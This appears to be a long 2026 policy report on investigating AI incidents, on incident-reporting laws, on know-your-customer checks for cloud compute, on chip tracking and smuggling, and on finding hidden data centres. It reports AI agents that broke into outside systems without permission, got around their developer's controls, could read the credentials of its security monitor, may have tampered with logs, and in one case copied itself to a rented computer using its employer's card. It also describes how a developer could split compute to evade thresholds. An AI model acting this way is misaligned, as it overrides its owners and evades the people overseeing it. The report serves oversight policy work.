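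Victims noticed quickly when an attack disrupted or damaged their systems. Quieter activity was discovered only when someone went through old records, so there are probably more incidents that nobody has found.

### Tracing an agent to its developer

A victim's logs usually show which commands arrived and from where, but not which model produced them. Hugging Face knew it faced thousands of automated actions but could not tell whether they came from a provider's model or an open-weight one. The developer's logs can show whether its model was responsible because they record each agent's task, its actions and often its written reasoning.

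Investigators can connect the two sets of logs by looking for details that appear in both. In the Hugging Face case, the matching credentials suggested that the two companies might be investigating the same attack. Hugging Face then reported that its records contained the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had found. Those details would be very hard to explain as coincidence.

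Outside researchers have neither set of logs, so they work from what agents leave on public sites. The Nightingale Collective rebuilt deleted pages of the German wiki from its edit history. It then compared the RubyGems packages with the wiki posts and found that the agents behind both had used the same methods to retrieve 49 of the same files. Hundreds of packages also had "oai" in their name or author field.

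Willison finds the resemblance to the wiki agents most convincing, because OpenAI had already confirmed that they were its own. The "oai" label is much weaker evidence, since anyone who wanted to frame OpenAI could have typed it. Such comparisons also depend on the first attribution, so if the researchers had been wrong about the wiki, they could easily have blamed the wrong company for RubyGems as well.

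OpenAI's confirmation settled both cases, but investigators can't count on getting confirmation from a developer. A developer may have deleted its logs or may not search thoroughly, and the agents may even have interfered with the records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. Investigators should therefore check a developer's logs against the victim's whenever they can.

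If the model is open-weight, investigators have no developer's logs to check, so they have to find the operator, perhaps through the account that rented the computers. Identifying the model also doesn't show who was at fault. For example, an outside partner built the tests involved in Anthropic's first four cases, so an investigator would need to find out who was responsible for blocking internet access.

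Police forces that want to use AI for this work should prepare in advance. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

### Whether the law required a report

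With no general federal duty to report, the answer depends on a collection of narrower rules.

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring developers to report AI systems that act without permission. A developer of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the text published by CounselStack. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

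The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), lists theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) says these risks include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control. The Hugging Face breach resembles these examples, but the statute also requires the risk to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

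Another category in the statute requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents got around controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI and whether the increase in risk was large enough. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

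California may still learn about such problems through another part of the law. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* says that incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, though the state will publish anonymised annual totals.

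New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply in July. After amendments, its definition of an incident largely follows California's, so it probably wouldn't have covered the breach even if it had been in effect.

The EU AI Act is the hardest to apply. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so stolen code and credentials do not clearly qualify. But OpenAI has signed the act's accompanying code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches,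 including cyberattacks.

If that deadline applied, it ran from 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence that its models were involved. A report to the AI Office was arguably compulsory because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offered commercially, took part in the attack. OpenAI could object that the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that it never offered to anyone. In September, Gizmodo quoted OpenAI as saying that it was working with dozens of regulators worldwide, but that statement does not show whether it filed a report with the AI Office.

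US securities rules require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. OpenAI was privately owned in July, so the rules did not apply to it. They will apply to Anthropic if its planned stock-market listing goes ahead, but an incident like the visa applications would probably be too minor to require disclosure.

All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. For the July breach, that duty would have fallen mainly on Hugging Face, which held the data. On 16 July, the company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data.

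| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Did it require a report of the July breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are at risk | No, according to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; five days for serious cyberattacks under the code | Arguably |
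| US securities rules | Investors | Four business days after the company judges it material | No, OpenAI was private |
| State data-breach laws | People affected, sometimes regulators | Varies by state | Only if it exposed protected personal data |
| White House demand of October 2026 | The government and affected parties | Immediately | No, it came later |

### The White House demand

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its new incidents, the force announced that AI companies must immediately disclose such incidents, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a recurrence, and it called this process "not optional".

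*US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News) points out that the statement named no penalty and no way to check whether companies comply. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October without discussing new laws or rules. The force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a reporting system that would warn the government early about breaches and hacks.

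Two days later Clayton said the force was considering mandatory reports. No binding federal rule appears to have followed by early December. The recommendations are due in February 2027. According to CNA, one of the bills before Congress would require companies to report attempts by their systems to evade human oversight.

The demand may still work, because the government can put pressure on AI companies in other ways. Earlier in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Anthropic warns investors in its stock-market listing documents that government bodies could target it selectively, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. A company deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident may worry more about an unpredictable government response than about a fixed fine.

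### Reporting incidents before anyone gets hurt

Ortega's 2025 proposal, which sets a 24-hour deadline, would count anything that weakened a provider's pre-release safety argument as an incident. It would therefore cover near misses as well as actual harm. Ortega bases this on the incident systems for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

The proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would not cover most of what happened at OpenAI. It might cover GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack, depending on what OpenAI had claimed. If OpenAI's safety argument relied on the model being unable to carry out such an attack, the breach disproved it. If the argument relied on the safeguards in the public version, the breach provided little evidence about it, because OpenAI had switched those safeguards off. Ortega notes that providers could also write safety arguments for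 internal use. After what happened in July, that seems like the most important part of the proposal.

OpenAI's own policy, announced in September 2026, is broader. The company promised to report unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, at any stage from development to public use. According to The Standard, the policy covers incidents even if they harmed no one. OpenAI published six new examples at once, including one in which a model created a document on the internet and then cited it as a source. The policy would clearly have covered both the Hugging Face breach and the message board in May.

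It is still voluntary, and OpenAI decides what qualifies. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that expanding existing laws would be more durable. OpenAI doesn't oppose legislation in principle, and its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

The deadline for reporting an incident matters as much as the definition of what must be reported. If California's law had covered near misses, its 15-day deadline would still have let OpenAI wait until 12 July to report the alert of 27 June. By then, the agents were already inside Hugging Face. A report of the server takeover found on 5 July would have been due on 20 July, a week after the breach ended. With a 24-hour deadline, the state would have received both reports before the attack, but it would also have needed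 experts able to recognise the danger within days.

### Mandatory reports and the fear of lawsuits

The best argument for mandatory reports is that other people need the information to protect themselves. The RubyGems agents tried to exploit a flaw that, according to Willison, the library did not patch until more than two months later. An early warning about the agents' methods might have helped its maintainers find the flaw sooner. Other AI companies could have checked whether their own agents were doing the same thing.

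Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, a nonprofit, for a national incident database. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials. They could choose whether to report near misses. Reporting the Hugging Face breach would probably have been voluntary too, which suggests that the mandatory list is too short.

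Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that overly sweeping requirements would burden companies and collect information nobody needs. Experience with bank reports lends this some support, and an agency would learn little from a separate notice every time a model cited its own document.

Thierer also warns that reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replies that reporting reduces that risk, because a company that shares incidents and learns from them can show a court that it acted reasonably. She is probably right about a company that responds well. But a report on the Hugging Face breach has to include the fact that employees saw a warning on 27 June and let the test continue. Any lawyer suing OpenAI would want to quote that, so a company in that position has good reason to write as little as possible.

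Keeping quiet has legal risks too. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI before the company published its technical report. The RubyGems case also suggests that outsiders may identify the culprit anyway, and a company then has to explain its silence as well as the attack. But these risks only deter companies that expect to be caught, and less noticeable incidents may never be discovered.

Legislators could reduce the conflict by barring people who sue from using the incident report as evidence, while leaving them free to demand the underlying logs and question employees. US law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil damages cases. California's exemption from public-records requests is less useful, because it keeps reports from journalists but doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy. Secrecy also hinders outside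 researchers, who made several of the 2026 discoveries by comparing public traces. An agency could keep a company's explanation confidential but publish the technical details that other victims need to search their logs.

With that protection, there is a strong case for requiring providers to report incidents, at least when an agent gets into an outside system without permission. These incidents are easier to define than dangerous behaviour in general, and they have an identifiable victim. The provider should tell both the government and the affected system's owner within a day or so. Less serious incidents could go into a periodic summary.

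The duty would also have to include looking for incidents, because a deadline that starts at discovery rewards a company for not searching its records. Anthropic found the visa applications and false murder tip only because it widened a search it could have stopped. A law could require developers to monitor agents during internal tests, keep the logs for a fixed period and search them again when a victim publicly reports an attack that looks automated. On 12 May, RubyGems announced that it had been attacked, so a search of OpenAI's logs that week might have identified the agents two months before they broke into Hugging Face.

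## Tracing AI chips and cloud computing customers

OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own logs for agents that had misbehaved, but a group training a model in secret won't do that for the authorities. The group still has to buy or rent chips, and its suppliers keep records of those transactions.

### Why large training runs leave commercial records

Cloud companies charge for AI chips by the hour. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that these companies therefore already know how many chips each customer uses, of what type and for how long. They can work this out without looking at the customer's data.

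Investigators can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips, their speed, the share of their capacity that training uses, and how long they run. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100, and training uses 40% of that capacity. In an hour, the chip performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days (2,160 hours), the developer needs about 32,000 chips.

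A January 2025 US government rule on exporting closed models set a cut-off of 10^26 operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The government never enforced the rule and has since rescinded it, but the number is still useful for identifying a very large training run.

It is hard to buy or rent 32,000 chips discreetly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 32,000 would cost around $1 billion. A buyer leaves a trail of invoices, bank transfers and delivery addresses. A customer renting this many chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team, which will want to know whether they can pay.

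Smaller runs leave much less of a trail. This table uses the same assumptions about speed and use:

| Size of run (operations) | Chip-hours | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69 million | 32,000 |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 3,200 |
| 4 × 10^24 (estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1) | 2.8 million | 1,300 |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | 320 |
| 10^22 | 6,900 | 3 |

A furniture importer with several thousand chips could therefore attempt the second run in the table, but the first would take it a couple of years.

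### Know-your-customer checks for compute

Banks have to establish who a customer is and look for signs of risk, which is called a know-your-customer check. Egan and Heim want the US government to require the same of companies that rent out large amounts of compute.

One proposal for checking cloud customers would start with a threshold close to the compute used to train GPT-4, a run that cost an estimated $50 million. In 2023, that threshold would have covered only a handful of models. A cloud company would keep a running total of each customer's compute use, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The company would have to complete its checks before the customer reached 100%, or cut the customer off.

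The company would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also identify everyone who owns at least a quarter of the customer or exercises substantial control over it, record their nationality, home address and identity number, and check the answers against official registries. The customer would have to explain in general terms what it would use the compute for and, if it planned to rent the chips to others, identify them.

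Next, the cloud company would compare the customer with a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Possible warning signs include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to supply
- owners, directors or internet traffic linked to a country of concern
- money from an unclear source
- a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

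The furniture importer would probably match the third sign, since a two-person furniture business doesn't normally have tens of millions of dollars to spend on chips. The cloud company would report matching customers to a new unit in the Commerce Department, which could order the company to pause or stop the service. The company would also keep records of every large request it granted or refused, so that investigators could review them later.

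For authorities, renting out chips has an advantage over selling them, because a cloud company can switch off a customer's access at any time, while a seller can't take back a chip once it has left the country.

The records show how much computing a customer does, but not what it is computing. Some cloud companies sell "confidential" services that make it technically impossible for them to find out. Running a finished model can take enormous amounts of compute, as training does, but Egan and Heim hope that the type of cluster, the connections between chips and the pattern of use will help distinguish the two. Failed experiments also count towards the total, and a developer may use two to four times as much compute as the final run needs. Crossing the threshold is therefore a good reason to question a customer, though it is only weak evidence of a secret project.

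Egan and Heim also hope that identity checks would stop a rogue AI agent from renting chips, since it is not a legal entity. This wouldn't help much at their threshold of 10^25 operations, because the bug-fixing agent that copied itself to a rented computer using its employer's card would use far fewer. They also suggest lighter checks for all cloud customers, which would be more likely to catch the agent, although it could still give its employer's name.

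Rules for tracing AI chips and cloud computing customers need penalties from the start. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply.

### How a developer could stay below the threshold

A developer could divide the run of 10^26 operations among ten cloud companies. Each would supply about 3,200 chips and see 10^25 operations, or 10% of the total. If every company applied a threshold of 10^26 to its own customers, the developer's usage would not reach even the 50% warning at any of them. Bank customers use the same trick, known as structuring, when they split a large cash deposit into several small ones.

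Dividing a training run among separate clusters slows it down because the chips have to exchange data constantly, so developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections. This makes structuring, or splitting transactions to stay below a reporting threshold, harder with compute than with cash. But a developer with a strong reason to hide may accept slower training, or rent from different companies for separate parts of the project.

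If the ten companies pooled their records, investigators could add up the totals and see the whole run. They would first have to link the ten accounts, much as Anthropic linked the accounts that were copying Claude. This is difficult if each account is in the name of a different shell company. Many honest businesses also use several cloud companies, so a match would only be a reason to look further.

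Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that share customer information may be breaking it. US authorities have accepted that companies can share information about cybersecurity threats, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance for compute. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

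Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match the ability produced by a run of 10^26 operations today with only 1.25 × 10^25. That would take about 4,000 chips for 90 days, or 400 chips from each of ten companies. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

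The government can lower the threshold to compensate, but the threshold then covers more universities and ordinary businesses. Scher and colleagues, who want an international halt to the most advanced AI development, would ban runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. They would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. By the arithmetic above, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the ban threshold. Rules that strict could work only if officials knew where nearly all AI chips were.

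### The 2024 proposal and the rule of November 2026

In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, proposed a rule for cloud companies in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024), the rule's two main parts would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any deal with a foreign person that could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. The companies would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers.

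The proposed rule has not advanced since public comments closed on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no later step, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not enacted. The AI reporting requirement rested partly on an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. But the identity checks came from an order Trump signed in 2021, and a presidential notice of March 2026 on govinfo extended the national emergency on which that order relies. Commerce could probably still revive the identity checks without waiting for Congress.

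In January 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill titled *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). It would make the Commerce Department require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and alert intelligence agencies if a customer was associated with certain foreign entities.

BIS has instead targeted Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Its new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides or will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Russia, Iran or about 20 other places.

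BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts that into 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40% use, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule should prevent a very large run at a single site. But the same chips could match the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about five months. The rule limits the size of the cluster, not the total number of operations, so a customer could perform more operations by running the cluster for longer.

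BIS expects the supplier to obtain records of the data centre's checks on its tenants, including whether Chinese companies secretly own any of them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives BIS a way to reach foreign cloud companies that ignore American regulators but need American chips.

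The text of the rule also covers structuring. It counts data centres that share work "as a unified whole" as one, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). However, BIS has not created a pool of records that would reveal such links, so each supplier has to find them itself.

Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

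The new rule is no substitute for the 2024 proposal. It doesn't cover chips inside the United States, so it doesn't apply to a Chinese company renting from a data centre in Virginia. It also doesn't cover a secret project run by an American, British or Indian company, however dangerous, because BIS wrote it to keep computing power from rival states. No general federal rule appears to require American cloud companies to identify the customers who rent their chips in the United States.

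BIS's legal authority to require licences for some cloud computing services is also doubtful. It used to advise that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over such services. The House has passed the bill (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), but it has not become law. BIS now maintains that some of these arrangements have needed a licence since 2023, but a court may doubt this because the agency asked Congress for the power to regulate them.

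### Following the chips themselves

Governments could instead track every chip from the factory onwards. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this approach loses less effectiveness than other methods as thresholds fall, because officials follow each chip without waiting for a large cluster to appear. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors, and only three firms make the special memory they need.

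Tracing is weakest for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. It attributed the rest to China (about 1.1 million) and to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners (3.4 million). If those 3.4 million chips are about as fast as an H100, 1% of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

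Export licences create the first record of where a chip is supposed to go. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed licence applications for certain chips to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The November rule added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

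American-owned recipients in the first five countries don't need a licence, but suppliers must file monthly reports on their shipments. These reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and the quantity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS could compare them with what it finds at the stated address. Much of the world is still outside this system. In March, Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have required permission for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

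Smugglers usually divert chips after the first legal sale. The researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips lawfully, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Sellers who check only the first buyer will find valid papers. They need to check whether the buyer has a building, a power supply and customers that could use the chips, and check again after delivery. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those disclosures would make some of this information easier to verify.

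Location verification uses signals from the chip itself to show roughly where it is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times how long it takes to get back a reply that cryptographically proves the chip's identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby.

For example, if a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay the signal from a nearby chip. An unplugged chip sends no reply, so inspectors would have to visit sites where chips had stopped replying, and most of those chips would probably be broken or in storage. The method also can't reveal who is using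 a chip, so it offers no protection against a Chinese company renting one that is where it should be.

Informants may know about chip smuggling. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible tip, and employers could not punish staff for reporting. A warehouse worker who relabels boxes has information that no database contains, and could earn a great deal by reporting it. Rewards will also attract false tips from competitors and disgruntled employees, though informants are paid only if the case succeeds.

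On 5 December 2026, none of these ideas had yet become US law:

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Leaders agreed to put it in the annual defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of the most advanced chips to China and restrict remote access | Leaders agreed to put it in the annual defence bill |
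| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pay informants | Passed by the Senate in May and sent to the House |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce license remote use of chips | Passed by the House |

The first two have a good chance of passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker who had to approve them did so on 3 December, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

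### Smuggling cases

In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. An indictment the previous November described smuggling through Thailand and Malaysia, two of the countries that BIS added to its licensing list a year later. The charges are only allegations, but the cases suggest that a smuggler can move many chips by using a plausible buyer in a third country.

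In 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly because of evidence that chips were going from Singapore to DeepSeek. Fraud may be easier to prove if smugglers lied to the seller, since prosecutors can focus on the lie and don't have to trace each chip to China.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting on Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, it put Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia on the Entity List.

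By then, the newspaper had reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Whatever Huang knew, a seller has little incentive to investigate one of its best customers closely. This is a serious problem for any system that relies on sellers to check their customers, and a good argument for random inspections by officials.

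The Entity List let the government act against Megaspeed without winning a criminal trial. The listing cuts off future supplies, but it doesn't bring back any chips that have already gone to China. Roughly a year also passed between the handover to the Justice Department and the listing, enough time for a developer to finish four 90-day training runs.

### Objections from industry

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized businesses, including web hosts and data centres, opposed the 2024 proposal because of its cost. Commerce had estimated that an identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which each review cost banks $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days.

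The strength of this objection depends on the customer's size. A $4,500 check adds less than 0.01% to the cost of a $50 million training run, but even $39 could wipe out the profit on a small website. The objection is strong against the 2024 proposal, which covered small foreign customers, but weak against Egan and Heim's scheme. It will get stronger if better algorithms force governments to lower the threshold. Delay may matter more than the fee, since a 210-day check would take longer than the training.

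The coalition also complained that a company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everybody. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, made the same point in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. The group also objected to storing foreign customers' payment details, internet addresses and access times for long periods, and argued that the Stored Communications Act forbids companies from giving the government some of this information without a subpoena or other legal process.

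Egan and Heim reply that a cloud company can run their scheme using billing records, without looking at the customer's code or data. This addresses the concern about content but not about identity, because the company would still hold the home addresses of a customer's owners. A high threshold would limit the harm because it would cover few people. The legal objection is harder to avoid, and Congress would probably have to create an exception or require officials to get a subpoena.

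Some critics doubt that identity checks work. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but argued that the proposed method would be ineffective. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce such abuse. This objection is persuasive for hackers, who need only a few servers and can rent them with a stolen identity. Someone who wants 32,000 chips has to convince a sales team and pay an enormous bill, which is much harder to do under a false name. However, Megaspeed's history suggests that a real company with a real address can still be a front.

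An industry group that includes Nvidia has objected to tracking the location of chips, calling it untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can track the location of chips for government audits. The industry will find it difficult to keep calling location tracking infeasible, but audits that use this software would still depend on Nvidia, which sells the chips.

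Finally, companies fear losing customers to foreign rivals with fewer rules. Egan and Heim share this concern and want other countries to adopt matching checks, starting with Europe and Japan, which have many data centres or powerful computers. The November rule reduces the risk of losing Chinese customers because it applies to American chips in any foreign data centre, whoever owns it. Other customers can still leave an American cloud company that asks too many questions. If Chinese chips become good enough, Chinese developers could train on those instead, leaving no record with any American company.

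## Finding undeclared data centres and hidden training

Sales records can show that several thousand AI chips are missing, but not where they are, so investigators then have to search for the building that houses them. An undeclared data centre is a site containing AI chips whose existence the operator has hidden from an authority entitled to know about it. The operator might be a company evading a regulator or a government breaking a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that even after a thorough effort to trace their owners, about a million of the world's leading AI chips would remain unaccounted for. A very large training run needs only a small fraction of that number.

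### How size affects detection

Most search methods depend on the size of the site, and electricity use is the simplest measure of size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). At that rate, 1,000 H100s draw about 1.3 MW, which is not unusual for a large hospital or hotel.

Newer chips do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a research group's profile of a Google site in Nebraska, the site has the computing power of about 199,000 H100s and its computers use 237 MW. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 it will have the power of 904,000 H100s on 395 MW. The electricity needed to match one H100 would fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. This table applies the 2028 figure to clusters of other sizes:

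| Computing power, in H100s | Electricity with H100s | Electricity at Omaha's projected 2028 efficiency | What the site looks like if it uses H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 44 MW | A very large building with its own substation |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 4.4 MW | A small building with the cooling towers of a much larger one |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 0.44 MW | A building with the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket |
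| 100 | 0.13 MW | 0.04 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

Smaller clusters can be hidden in far more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, so lowering the search threshold to 0.1 MW means checking roughly 25 times as many sites. The estimate probably misses many Chinese and company-owned facilities, and it counts only known data centres. A hidden one may be registered as something else, and the United States alone has millions of commercial buildings where a 0.1 MW load would not stand out.

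### Satellite and infrared images

In a satellite photograph, a large data centre appears as a wide, flat-roofed building next to cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. The cooling equipment is often the best clue. About 10,000 H100 chips fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but give off enough heat to need cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Below 5 to 10 MW, cooling towers are no longer economical and operators use the same chillers as other buildings, so cooling equipment is less useful for identifying these smaller data centres.

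Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW. They rely on a single analysis, in which image-recognition software identified every data centre above that size in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Recognising data centres in a sample is much easier than finding them in a whole country, where even a low rate of false alarms would mean mistaking many warehouses for data centres.

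The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more pessimistic. It warns that even sites of 50 to 100 MW or more may look too generic for analysts to find unless they already know the location. A warehouse can have the same roof and footprint as a data centre, and the main difference may be the lorries and loading bays around its edge.

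Images are much more useful once someone has named a site. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. A satellite image from less than three weeks earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations. The same month, photographs from a commissioned flight over xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permits for only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

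Neither kind of photograph shows the chips. Analysts can estimate a site's power use by counting its cooling units, but Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half its estimate.

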